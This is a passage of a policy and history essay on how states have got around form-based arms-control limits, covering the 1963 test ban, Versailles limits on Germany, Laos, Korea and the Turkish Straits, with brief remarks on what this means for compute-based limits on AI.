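# Limiting the Form or the Capability: Loopholes in Arms Control and What They Mean for Limits on AI

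## What it means to limit form instead of capability

Arms control agreements restrict how states develop, own, deploy or use weapons. Governments usually enter them because they fear what a rival's forces could do in a war, but the rules often limit something easier to see, such as the size of a ship, the place where a bomb may explode, or the kind of person who may serve abroad. Such a rule is a form-based limit. It restricts an observable feature of an activity (who does it, with what vehicle, where, or by what method), regardless of what the activity can achieve. A capability-based limit restricts what a force, a weapon or an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do.

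Most agreements fall somewhere between limiting form and limiting capability. The Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990 allowed NATO and the Warsaw Pact 20,000 tanks each, and an old tank counted the same as a new one. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went a step toward limiting capability by banning American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, as the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *How to control?* sets out. But the ban covered conventional missiles as well as nuclear ones, so compliance did not depend on what a missile carried. Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, likewise find that the parties to several Cold War treaties worried about the payload but regulated the missile, because they could observe the missile. A 1995 ban on blinding lasers is even further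 from limiting visible form. It sets no threshold for a laser's power and depends on whether the designers meant the weapon to blind people permanently.

### The test ban of 1963

The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on August 5, 1963. The treaty banned nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground explosions stayed legal as long as the radioactive debris did not leave the testing state's territory, according to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*.

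The governments had spent years discussing a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. No technical expert had produced either number, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out; each was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that officials disagreed even within President Kennedy's administration about how many inspections they needed.

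In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow inspections. He told the American negotiator, Averell Harriman, that even one inspection would help spies, and he compared US assurances to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room and leave the bacon (Kimball and Boese, 2003, *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*). Once the negotiators dropped underground tests from the text, they no longer needed inspections (JFK Library, *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*), and they finished in under two weeks.

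Testing went on. The yearly figures in the table *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006* add up as follows for the three signatories:

| Years | In the atmosphere or under water | Underground | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1963 | 457 | 136 | 31 |
| 1964–1992 | 0 | 1,199 | 41 |

The Soviet Union carried out two underground tests through the end of 1963 and 494 afterward. The figures show that the signatories followed the treaty's rule while continuing to test. The higher average after the treaty does not mean that the treaty increased testing, since the earlier period includes the first years of the atomic age, when bombs were few, and a pause of nearly three years that began in 1958. The busiest year, 1962, came before the treaty, with 178 tests worldwide.

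To win the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy pledged an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories, Kimball and Boese report. They judge that the treaty achieved its main purpose of cutting radioactive fallout, although two countries that had not signed kept testing above ground, France until 1974 and China until 1980. The US State Department, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, says the treaty "did not have much practical effect on the development of nuclear weapons". Restricting the form of tests reduced fallout because the fallout came from that form, but it hardly limited weapons development because underground tests could also lead to better warheads.

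As a side effect, the public pressed less hard for a complete ban once the most visible part of the arms race was gone. Governments did not finish one until 1996, and it had still not entered into force as of October 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

### Why negotiators choose form

A government can check a limit on visible features from outside, using satellites, spies and newspapers. To check a limit on capability, it generally has to get inside, where it also learns other things. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) builds a theory on this difference. It argues that states refuse inspections because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base. Fear of secret cheating, the common explanation for the shortage of agreements, is therefore incomplete, since a state could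 remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors.

In their model one state could arm in secret while another watches. A deal without inspections is possible if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. W − V is how much better off the cheater is with the new weapons than with the punishment for a failed attempt. k is the cost of arming, and δ is the weight the players give to the next round. The left side is what the cheater would lose if discovered, and the right side is the temptation to cheat. Better detection raises the left side.

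If the watcher's own intelligence services supply a high enough τ, the agreement doesn't need inspectors. Otherwise the other state has to open up, and each increase in τ may also improve the watcher's prospects in a war. Past some point, the watcher would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. A deal therefore needs enough openness to reassure the watcher without endangering the other state, and sometimes no level of openness does both.

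Coe and Vaynman test this on several cases. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build in open yards. They failed to limit aircraft and land forces. Airliners could become bombers, and Britain resisted inspections that would have shown how low its stocks of war material had fallen. Another case is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, partly because the office that had concealed those programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow.

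The INF Treaty suggests that the severity of the trade-off between verification and secrecy depends on engineering and politics as well as on the weapon. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realized that they could not accept their own proposal. A later design for the same missiles let inspectors into one production plant and gave them a sensor that would identify banned missiles without revealing the details of permitted ones. Soviet leaders, meanwhile, had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence more than secrets.

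Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, ask which technologies make the trade-off worst. Almost every military technology has civilian uses, so that fact alone explains little. They separate distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, from integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Poor distinguishability means that inspectors must look harder. High integration means that they see more secrets when they do. Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 weapon technologies and got roughly this pattern:

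| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range rockets from 1970 | Deals with little intrusion: warships, aircraft |
| Hard to tell apart | Deals with intrusive inspection: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", almost no deals: drones, cyber weapons |

The dataset excludes parts that are not weapons in themselves, such as microprocessors, so it does not cover the chips used for AI. The War on the Rocks essay treats large AI computing clusters as an awkward case between missile silos and biotechnology. A cluster is hard to hide because it is big and draws a lot of power, but the same machines may run a chatbot in the morning and intelligence analysis in the afternoon.

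*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, a study from Uppsala University (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026), sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by their level of oversight. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight at all. In the strictest group, an independent body verifies compliance. Between these, states report on themselves or only consult one another. States made 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

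Wan and colleagues call the 40% a fragile political choice, and some of it surely is. But states may still be able to check compliance with an agreement that has no oversight clause. The naval powers of the 1920s wrote no verification provision into their treaty and relied on being able to see each other's shipyards. Wan and colleagues also hold that verification requires mutual trust, while Coe and Vaynman argue nearly the reverse, that sufficient monitoring removes the need for trust.

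### The legal routes around a limit

The weakness of a count shows up in a very simple model:

capability = number of units × capability per unit

A force's total capability is the number of units times the capability of each, and a cap on the number leaves the capability of each unit free to grow. Suppose a treaty halves a force from 200 missiles to 100, and engineers then make each missile 10% more capable every year. Because 1.1 to the power of 7.3 is about 2, the force regains its old strength in a little over seven years without anyone breaking the treaty. Real forces also contain several kinds of unit, so their total capability is a sum of such products, and a cap on one kind leaves the others unrestricted.

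A party that wants to keep its capability can take any of four routes without breaking the wording:

- Substitution moves effort from the restricted form to an unrestricted one that does the same job. The testing states did this when they moved from the open air to shafts and tunnels.
- Relabelling gives a restricted thing an unrestricted name or legal status, so that it drops out of the count. The drafters of 1963 blocked this route in the three environments they covered by banning weapon tests "or any other nuclear explosion". A government could not set off a bomb in the air and call it civil engineering.
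- Relocation means doing the restricted thing where the rule does not reach. A company might train an AI model in a country that has stayed out of an agreement on training.
- Improvement within the limit makes each permitted unit more capable, as missile designers did by fitting several warheads to one missile, and as AI developers do when better algorithms yield a stronger model below the same compute threshold (an amount of training computation above which legal duties or bans apply).

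Any of these is a loophole if it obeys the rule's words but defeats its purpose, whereas a violation breaks the words, and the violator usually hides or denies it. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled the military objecting that the Soviets might test bombs behind the moon. That would have been a violation, since the treaty covers outer space. A test in a Soviet mine shaft was legal unless it spread radioactive debris beyond the country's borders. The National Security Archive (2013) describes American and Soviet underground tests that did vent radioactive gas and particles across borders, and an understanding between the two governments that spared both public criticism over possible breaches.

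### Restraint or redirection

Simple rules have a fairly good record. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed arms control attempts since antiquity and found that complete bans on a weapon generally fared better than rules that allowed it in some circumstances. They take the idea of a focal point from Thomas Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict*. A focal point is a line so obvious that each rival expects the other to settle on it, such as "no gas". Restrictions on bombing cities were harder to keep. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in reply, and restraint collapsed.

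Simplicity is only one of their criteria. They also weigh a weapon's military value against its perceived horribleness, and ask whether forces can comply in practice, whether rivals can verify compliance, and how many countries must join. The effects of these factors are hard to separate. They say arms control succeeds most often with weapons that are not especially valuable, so some simple bans may have held because few generals wanted the weapon. The American and Soviet missile treaties lasted for years despite having complicated rules and covering very valuable weapons, though it helped that they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

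The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail* (1992) that states hostile enough to need arms control will not accept limits that matter, and that states that could accept such limits do not need them. An occasional paper from the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) follows Gray in doubting that opponents will limit "the capabilities they deem critical to their political goals". If that is right, limits on form survive because they leave the critical capabilities unrestricted, and states keep competing in areas the limits do not cover. Sometimes a government wants this result. Maurer, in *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), lists advantage alongside disarmament and stability as a reason to negotiate, and finds all three in the Nixon administration's work on the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

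The disagreement is partly about how to measure success. Scharre and Lamberth call an agreement successful when it restrains what states do, and the test ban did that. Gray's followers ask whether the ban left anyone facing a weaker opponent, and it did not. The effect of limiting a form depends largely on how well the unrestricted form does the same job and how much it costs. Underground testing was a good enough replacement for the superpowers but a less attractive one for poorer countries. The historian Richard Rhodes, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, credits the treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons because it made testing much more expensive.

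## Limits on who may serve: Germany after 1919 and Laos after 1962

After Napoleon defeated Prussia, he made it accept the Paris convention of September 1808, which capped its army at 42,000 men for ten years and banned it from raising a militia. France kept garrisons in several Prussian fortresses, so its officers could see roughly how many Prussian soldiers were under arms. But the cap applied only to the men serving at any one time, so it did not limit how many could pass through the ranks in turn.

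Gerhard von Scharnhorst, who was rebuilding the Prussian army, used that gap. Under his Krümper system, each company sent three to five trained men home every month and took in recruits to replace them. A company could train 36 to 60 extra men a year this way without growing. Older accounts put the hidden reserve at 150,000 men, but later historians put it much lower, some at little more than 30,000. Most of the men Prussia added for the war of 1813 were new conscripts and militia, so the loophole probably mattered less than the older accounts suggest.

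The arithmetic behind it is simple:

men trained per year = size of the army ÷ years each man serves

A cap on the size of an army leaves the length of service free, and a government that wants a reserve will shorten it.

### Twelve years instead of one

In March 1919 the Allied leaders in Paris nearly gave Germany the same opening. A committee under Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the French commander of the Allied armies, proposed a German army of 200,000 conscripts, each serving for one year. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, said this would give Germany two million trained men in ten years and four million in twenty. Foch replied that such conscripts would only be "soldiers of a sort". He thought an army's quality depended on its cadres, the officers and sergeants who train and lead everyone else, and that even a small professional army could supply cadres for a very large one.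 Robert Lansing, the American secretary of state, said Germany already had two or three million trained soldiers, so the real question was how to make it hand over its surplus weapons.

In *Disarmament in Perspective*, a study for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, Burns and Urquidi (1968) think that Lloyd George and Foch made military arguments for domestic political reasons. Lloyd George had promised voters to abolish conscription, at least in Germany, and Foch seems to have wanted to protect short conscription in France. If a long-service army was as strong as Foch claimed, France had reason to adopt one, but it didn't.

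Lloyd George got his way on the length of service, and France on the size of the army. The negotiators treated 140,000 long-service men as roughly equal to 200,000 conscripts because, as the French premier Georges Clemenceau explained, half the men in a short-service army are still in training at any time. Foch then demanded a cut to 100,000. The American general Tasker Bliss objected that Germany could not safely keep order with fewer than 140,000, but the British deferred to France as the country most at risk.

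The resulting rules appear in the Office of the Historian's *Chapter III.—Recruiting and military training*. Germany had to abolish conscription and recruit volunteers. Sergeants and privates had to serve for twelve consecutive years, and new officers for twenty-five. To stop Germany from enlisting men for twelve years and releasing them after one, the treaty capped early discharges at 5% of the army's permitted strength in any year. The effect on the number of trained men is large:

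| Rule | Men trained per year | Total after 12 years |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 men serving one year (Foch's draft) | 200,000 | 2,400,000 |
| 100,000 men serving one year | 100,000 | 1,200,000 |
| 100,000 men serving twelve years | about 8,300 | 100,000 |
| The same, with 5,000 men a year leaving after three years | about 12,100 | 145,000 |

The last row shows that Germany could train almost 50% more men by using its whole discharge allowance, but could not rebuild a mass reserve. The twelve-year rule was a well-designed fix for the Prussian loophole.

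The drafters also tried to stop Germany from continuing military activity under another name or in another country. According to the Office of the Historian's *Chapter I.—Effectives and cadres of the German Army*, Germany had to dissolve its General Staff, the body that planned its wars, and could not reconstitute it "in any form". Police numbers could grow only in proportion to population growth since 1913, and the police could not assemble for military training. Other articles banned shooting clubs and veterans' societies from involvement in military matters and barred Germany from sending military missions abroad. The treaty also limited ships and naval crews.

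### A small army built to lead a larger one

Hans von Seeckt, who commanded the German army from 1920 to 1926, trained the 100,000 men as a cadre for a later expansion, as Foch had warned. Some writers claim that 40,000 of them were non-commissioned officers (NCOs). Burns and Urquidi do not vouch for that figure, but they compare it with an imperial army of about two million men that had some 120,000 NCOs, or 6%. At that ratio, 40,000 NCOs could staff an army of more than 650,000. In March 1926 the Conference of Ambassadors, the Allied body that supervised the treaty, limited NCOs to 25% of the enlisted men. With 96,000 enlisted men, Germany could still have 24,000 NCOs, enough for an army of 400,000 at the same ratio.

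A bigger army needed more than sergeants. In late 1933 Hitler decided to triple the army to 300,000 men, and he needed about 18 months to do it because Germany was short of weapons and equipment. It was also very short of trained staff officers. Foch was right about the value of cadres, but Lansing's point about weapons seems at least as important.

Burns and Urquidi conclude that Germany's secret violations between 1920 and 1932 did not add much to its strength. The army improved mainly through lawful means, such as choosing recruits carefully, enforcing discipline and building good command. Inspectors could not report these improvements as violations.

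### Loopholes and violations

Germany's other methods varied a good deal in their legal standing:

| What Germany did | Route around the limit | Standing under the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for private firms to develop weapons abroad | Relocation | Probably a loophole |
| Moved the General Staff's work into other offices | Relabelling | Disputed |
| Kept police in barracks and took them on army maneuvers | Relabelling | A violation where the police received military training |
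| Discharged men early beyond the 5% ceiling | Rotation, as in Prussia | Violation |
| Trained military pilots in the Soviet Union | Relocation | Violation |

The General Staff is the hardest case. Seeckt spread its functions over several offices, above all the Truppenamt, or "troop office", whose sections handled operations, organization, statistics and training. The historian Harold Gordon argued that the Truppenamt was legal and necessary, since any army needs a staff. Burns and Urquidi find the law unclear, because the ban named the "Great General Staff" and not the ordinary staff that runs operations. That reading is hard to reconcile with the ban's words "all similar organisations" and "in any form". The army was not always careful about the distinction. British intelligence found a section called "Generalstab" in the ministry's telephone directory, although the official army list omitted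 it.

The Allies, too, relabelled some police. In 1920 they raised the ceiling on police to 150,000. In December 1926 they lowered it to 140,000, but on the same day, as the Office of the Historian records, they moved 15,000 forest guards and night watchmen out of the police category. The total including these men therefore rose from 150,000 to 155,000. The Allies had also forced Germany to disband its security police, which had machine guns and armored cars, but much the same force soon reappeared as the Schutzpolizei, with former army officers in charge. By the summer of 1935 Germany had incorporated militarized police into its army as three infantry divisions.

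The treaty's lack of deadlines also caused trouble. Private armed groups recruited freely during the seven months between its signing and its taking effect. The clause on associations set no deadline and barred them from "military matters" without mentioning police work, so some groups could call themselves auxiliary police. The Allies had to close these gaps with new agreements at Boulogne and Spa in the summer of 1920, and many later complaints against the groups rested more on those agreements than on the treaty.

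The flying school at Lipetsk, south of Moscow, was more clearly a violation, since the treaty banned German military aviation altogether. The army founded the school in 1924 and trained about 120 fighter pilots there by 1933, along with nearly 100 observers by 1930. In the late 1920s it spent around two million marks on Lipetsk out of an air budget of nearly ten million. German officials maintained that the design of submarines in the Netherlands and aircraft in Sweden was the work of private companies outside Germany. Burns and Urquidi accept that this was probably within the letter of the treaty, even when the armed forces paid for it.

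The League of Nations later tried to solve the police problem in a draft disarmament convention, which never took effect. The draft, which the National Library of Scotland has put online, counted police, customs officials and forest guards as military formations if their officers, training and equipment made them so, "whatever their legal purpose". This moved the rule toward a capability-based limit. But the draft measured the size of a force by its average daily strength, the total days of duty performed in a year divided by the days in the year. By that measure, 100,000 men who serve for a year and go home count the same as 100,000 who stay for twelve. On its own, the counting rule would have allowed Scharnhorst's rotation again.

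### What the inspectors found

The Allies had far more access to Germany than most inspectors get. The army commission started with 337 officers and about 700 other staff, and it could visit barracks and factories. But it could not enforce anything, and German liaison officers sometimes delayed visits or failed to turn up. After France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in January 1923, inspections practically stopped for almost two years.

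Inspections resumed in September 1924 with a general inspection of nearly 800 visits in six weeks. In January 1925 the Allies reported that Germany had rebuilt the General Staff under another name, was training short-term recruits and had left the police with a military character. A fuller report in June listed thirteen violations. The commission estimated in 1925 that the army had at least 180,000 men and that early discharges had reached 25% of its strength.

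The Allies could not agree what to do about these findings. Britain thought Germany had essentially disarmed and the remaining defaults were minor, while France wanted proof that Germany was both unable and unwilling to attack. On December 11, 1926, the Allied governments announced that the inspectors would leave, although a press dispatch of the same date in Papers Past's *Disarming Germany* reported that the Allied military experts unanimously considered the disarmament incomplete. The last commission closed on January 31, 1927. In March 1931 the ambassadors were still dissatisfied with Germany's compliance on the size of the army, the police and private associations.

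Documents captured after the Second World War support both the British and the French view. In February 1927 General Wilhelm Heye told the German cabinet that the army controlled about 350,000 illegal rifles and 12,000 machine guns, but he thought it had only enough ammunition for one day of battle. Germany had cheated, but it was in no position to start a war.

Burns and Urquidi find that the inspectors uncovered all the significant violations of the early 1920s, though they admit that the violators may not have recorded everything. More surprisingly, they find that ordinary military attachés did about as well after 1927, and that Germany did not speed up its rearmament when the inspectors left. The British estimated, for example, that Germany trained about 7,000 men beyond the legal limits in 1929. This was a serious breach, since twelve-year service would produce only about 8,300 trained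 men a year, but it was still far short of a mass reserve.

But secret intelligence was less useful for enforcement. In 1933 France compiled a dossier on German rearmament and asked Britain to check it. The British War Office agreed with about 90% of the evidence. The foreign secretary, John Simon, still refused to help bring a case before the League, partly because he did not want to upset the disarmament talks in Geneva, and partly because Britain could not reveal its sources. An inspection body could have published its evidence. Britain probably would not have acted even then, given how it had treated the inspectors' findings in 1926.

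### Laos: a wide definition without access

In the early 1960s the United States backed one side in Laos's civil war, while North Vietnam, the Soviet Union and China backed the communist Pathet Lao. President Kennedy decided to seek a neutral Laos. His secretary of state, Dean Rusk, told him in February 1962 that the plan depended on effective enforcement "machinery", according to *The Unraveling of the 1962 Geneva Accord*. Fourteen governments signed a declaration of neutrality on July 23, 1962, with a protocol requiring foreign forces to leave.

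The protocol's drafters anticipated that soldiers might return under another title. They defined foreign military personnel to include advisers, instructors, technicians and observers, as well as "foreign civilians connected with the supply, maintenance, storing and utilization of war materials". On paper, this closed the loophole more firmly than anything in the Treaty of Versailles, because it classified people by their job, whether or not they wore a uniform.

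Foreign military personnel had to leave Laos by October 7, 1962. More than 600 American military advisers left through the official checkpoints, but the inspectors counted only about 40 North Vietnamese leaving. Some 7,000 North Vietnamese soldiers remained, a figure that also appears in *International Conference on the Settlement of the Laotian Question*. Their presence plainly violated the agreement, and North Vietnam did not admit they were there.

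The United States withdrew its uniformed advisers but had civilians continue much of their work. Its aid agency set up a Requirements Office in Laos, staffed largely by retired officers, to manage military supplies. Air America, an airline secretly owned by the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), kept flying under contract to the aid agency, and two CIA officers stayed with Hmong forces in the mountains. The protocol let the Lao government import conventional arms that it considered necessary for its defense, so American deliveries could be legal. But the definition covered civilians like the retired officers who stored and distributed those arms, so their new status was not a loophole. The airline is harder to classify because it could legitimately carry rice to villagers but not supplies to a foreign-run guerrilla force, and an inspector would have had to open the cargo to tell which a flight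 was carrying.

India, Canada and Poland supplied the inspectors, and India chaired the commission. A majority of the three could start an investigation, but the commission could declare a violation of the troop rules only if all three agreed, which gave communist Poland a veto. The commission also needed the consent of the Lao government, a coalition that included the Pathet Lao. The Pathet Lao kept inspectors out of much of the territory it held, where most of the North Vietnamese were.

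The clauses on Germany's General Staff and police were more open to dispute than the definition used in Laos, yet inspectors who could enter barracks and offices compiled long lists of breaches. The Laos definition was far better but led to almost no findings, because nobody could apply it to the people it described. It also constrained the two sides unequally, since American advisers worked in towns and with the royal army, where they were easy to count, while North Vietnamese soldiers moved through forest near their own border.

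But access might not have saved the agreement. The CIA officers in the mountains soon reported that the North Vietnamese had stayed, so the American government had this information anyway. A formal finding would have made the breach harder to deny, but the commission would still have had no way to remove 7,000 soldiers. North Vietnam needed the trails through Laos for its war in South Vietnam, and the United States later turned to bombing.

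### Soldiers as "civil police" in Korea

The Korean armistice of 1953 created a demilitarized zone between the two armies. Under the text in the Ford Library, only people concerned with civil administration and relief could enter, unless the Military Armistice Commission, on which both sides sat, specifically authorized someone else. The next paragraph, which the USC US-China Institute reproduces, limits each side to 1,000 people at any one time for administration and relief. It lets the commission decide the number of "civil police" and their weapons.

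The commission then agreed that soldiers could do the job. The index to the United Nations Command's *UNC Subsequent Agreements* (2018) lists an agreement on using military police as civil police in the zone and on the types of weapons they may use. Unlike with Germany's barracked police, both sides agreed in writing to call these forces civilian, so the label itself breaks no rule. South Korean soldiers on patrol in the zone wear badges identifying them as civil police, and both armies have built fortified guard posts there. In May 2020 North Korean troops fired on a South Korean post, and the soldiers there fired back with machine guns. The United Nations Command found that both sides had violated the armistice.

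## Limits on passage: warships in the Turkish Straits

The Black Sea's only outlet is the Bosporus, a channel that runs through Istanbul and narrows to about 700 meters. From there, ships cross the Sea of Marmara and reach the Mediterranean through a second strait, the Dardanelles. The Ottoman Empire held both shores for more than 500 years, and Turkey holds them now. A government that decides which warships may pass also decides how strong a fleet outsiders can bring into the Black Sea and how much of Russia's fleet there can leave.

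Rules on passage can therefore substitute for limits on naval power, and they are easier to check, since a warship can hardly pass through a large city unnoticed. But they are form-based limits that depend on a ship's type, size and flag, and they do not restrict what a state builds on its own Black Sea coast. Yılmaz Altuğ counts more than twenty modern treaties that mention the Straits, five of them written only to regulate passage.

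From 1841 the European powers kept the Straits closed to foreign warships whenever the Ottoman Empire was at peace. The closure kept Russia's Black Sea Fleet away from British trade routes and the British navy away from Russia's southern coast. *Soviet Carriers in the Turkish Straits* (Miller and Hine, 1990) recounts how Russia learned the value of that protection in the Crimean War, when the sultan opened the Straits to his British and French allies and they took Sevastopol.

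### The Volunteer Fleet in 1904

Russia went to war with Japan in February 1904 and soon ran short of warships in the east. The Japanese had sunk, disabled or trapped its squadron at Port Arthur, and the closure of the Straits kept the Black Sea Fleet at home. Two days after the fighting began, a British minister told Parliament that he had no reason to expect Russia to send warships through the Straits, which would be a "distinct violation" of its treaties (Hansard, 1904).

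Russia also had the Volunteer Fleet, a state-supported shipping line whose fast steamers carried passengers and freight in peacetime and could serve the navy in war. A naval officer had supervised the building of one steamer, the Smolensk, ostensibly for the passenger route to the Far East. There was also a precedent for sending naval vessels through as merchant ships, since four Russian torpedo boats had passed under the commercial flag in the winter of 1902–03, reportedly without cannon. Britain sent the Ottoman government a note about it and did nothing more, as the prime minister admitted in Hansard's *Russian Cruisers and the Dardanelles*.

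On July 6 and 7, 1904, the Smolensk and the Peterburg sailed through the Straits under the commercial flag. *The War in the Orient in the Light of International Law*, a law review article of the time, mentions a third steamer and reports that at least one of the ships flew a Red Cross flag and was painted white like a hospital ship. Once in open water, the ships showed their guns and began stopping neutral vessels that might be supplying Japan. On July 13 the Peterburg seized the British steamer Malacca in the Red Sea. The Malacca carried about 4,000 tons of mixed cargo, including 23 tons of munitions that the British government was sending to its own dockyards in Hong Kong and Singapore. The Spectator's *News of the Week* (1904) reported that two days later the Smolensk stopped a German mail steamer and took all its mail for Japan.

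The Ottoman authorities did check for weapons. Less than a month earlier, they had made a British yacht unload two toy saluting cannon, according to a correspondent quoted in the Manawatu Herald's *The War* (1904). The yacht's cannon were in plain sight, unlike the steamers' guns.

Hansard records the protest that Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, made to Russia. He argued that if the Peterburg was a warship when it went through the Straits, Russia had broken the closure treaties, and if it was a peaceful ship, it could not become a warship shortly afterward and harass neutral trade. The first objection was stronger because it rested on a treaty. No treaty governed when or where a merchant ship might become a warship, so Lansdowne could only call the Peterburg's conversion "intolerable".

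Russia gave way anyway, releasing the Malacca at Algiers on July 27, freeing two other steamers and withdrawing the cruisers from the Red Sea. In August the Ottoman government obtained a written Russian statement that Volunteer Fleet ships on later sailings would fly the commercial flag "during the whole voyage", carry no arms or munitions, and not change into cruisers. Lansdowne told the Lords, according to Hansard, that it would be "almost grotesque" to treat the voyage as ending at the Dardanelles. This fix extended the rule from the moment of passage to the ship's conduct afterward. The Ottomans could not watch a steamer in the Red Sea, so they would have had to rely on complaints from the ships it stopped.

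### What the 1907 conference settled

General Laurie, a member of Parliament, had asked in July 1904 whether a ship could change its status on the high seas or had to do so in a home port (Hansard gives the question and a minister's request to postpone it). Governments took up the subject at the Hague peace conference of 1907. The resulting treaty appears in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Hague Convention VII relating to the Conversion of Merchant Ships into War-Ships*. It set six conditions for a converted merchant ship to have the rights of a warship:

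- The state whose flag it flies controls it directly and takes responsibility for it.
- It bears the outward marks of that state's warships.
- Its commander holds a state commission and appears on the navy's list of officers.
- Its crew is under military discipline.
- It obeys the laws of war.
- The government adds it to the public list of warships as soon as possible.

These conditions made it harder for a ship to switch between merchant vessel and cruiser without anyone taking responsibility. But the delegates could not agree on Laurie's question, so the preamble leaves the place of conversion outside the treaty. The introduction to lagen.nu's *Hague Convention (VII) on Conversion of Merchant Ships* (1907) explains that they also failed to settle whether a converted ship could become a merchant ship again before the war ended. Russia could have met all six conditions in 1904 by commissioning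 the Peterburg in the Red Sea and announcing it promptly.

The Ottoman government saw the gap. In its reservation, reproduced in the Treaty Database's *Convention relative to the conversion of merchant ships into war-ships* (1907), it would not promise to recognize as warships any merchant ships converted in Ottoman waters or on the high seas "on the opening of hostilities". Read literally, even this reservation would not have covered the Peterburg, which changed its status five months into the war. The Ottoman Empire signed the treaty, but neither the empire nor Turkey ever ratified it.

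### The Montreux rules

After the First World War an international commission supervised the Straits, and Turkey had to keep the shores demilitarized. Turkey asked for a new arrangement in April 1936, when it no longer trusted the League of Nations to protect it. The Soviet Union wanted the Black Sea closed to outside navies and open to its own, while Britain wanted freer access. After four weeks of talks at Montreux in Switzerland, ten states agreed on a compromise that let Turkey fortify the Straits and put it in charge of applying the rules. The main limits on warships in peacetime, from the Centre for International Law's *1936 Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (1936), are these:

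| | Black Sea states | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to Turkey | 8 days | 8 days, preferably 15 |
| Foreign warships in transit at one time | 9 ships and 15,000 tons in all, but a larger capital ship may pass alone with up to two destroyers | 9 ships and 15,000 tons in all |
| Total in the Black Sea | No limit | 30,000 to 45,000 tons |
| Length of stay | No limit | 21 days |
| Submarines | Only to join their base after construction or purchase elsewhere, or to go out for repair | No right of passage |

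Submarines that pass must travel singly, by day and on the surface. Navies from outside the Black Sea may send only smaller warships, a class that excludes any ship with a gun above 8 inches. According to *Naval Arms Control 1936*, this kept Germany's new "pocket battleships" out of the Black Sea, a major Soviet aim.

The ceiling for outside navies depends on the strongest fleet in the Black Sea. Let G be the tonnage that fleet has gained since 1936. If G is below 10,000, the ceiling stays at 30,000 tons. Above that,

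ceiling = 30,000 + G, up to a maximum of 45,000

A gain of 12,000 tons would therefore raise the ceiling to 42,000, of which a single outside state could use 28,000, or two-thirds. Black Sea states report their tonnage to Turkey twice a year so it can update the ceiling. The ceiling reached its maximum long ago. SLDinfo's *The Montreux Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits* (2014) gives the limits as 45,000 tons for all outside navies and 30,000 for any one of them. Tonnage is also a poor guide to strength now that ships carry missiles, which the 1936 definitions do not mention.

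States have found ways around several of these rules. The notice period was meant to give warning, but from 1967 the Soviet navy filed "contingency declarations" for ships it might not send. Each notice is good for five days from the stated date, so a navy that files often enough always has a ship cleared to leave. Miller and Hine report that the practice helped the Soviets reinforce the Mediterranean in the crises of 1970 and 1973. According to the encyclopedia article *Montreux Convention Regarding the Regime of the Straits*, Russia later sent submarines out for "maintenance" in the Baltic, but they then spent long periods in the Mediterranean. Outside navies can keep a permanent presence by replacing each ship with another after 21 days. Unlike the Prussian army's rotation of recruits, this does not build up a reserve, because the ceiling applies to all the ships present.

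The convention also left the 1904 loophole open. It treats every ship outside the annex's warship definitions as a merchant vessel, and it lets merchant vessels pass with any cargo, even in wartime if Turkey is neutral. No article covers a ship that changes its status after leaving the Straits.

### The Kiev

The Soviet Union built the *Kiev*, its first large ship with a through flight deck, on the Black Sea but intended to use it elsewhere. The ship displaced 40,000 tons and had a 600-foot flight deck (Froman, 1977, *Kiev and the Montreux Convention*). It passed through the Straits on July 18, 1976. The Soviet navy called it an "antisubmarine cruiser", and Turkey let it through on that basis.

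The label worked because the annex defines an aircraft carrier by its main purpose, as a warship designed or adapted "primarily for the purpose of carrying and operating aircraft at sea". A ship with a flight deck is not a carrier if it has another main purpose. Calling the Kiev an "antisubmarine cruiser" implied that its main purpose was to hunt submarines and that its aircraft were one means of doing so. The annex has no category called "cruiser", but it treats any surface warship above 10,000 tons as a capital ship unless it is a carrier or an auxiliary. Once Turkey accepted that the Kiev was not a carrier, the ship's size helped it, because a Black Sea state may send out a capital ship of any tonnage.

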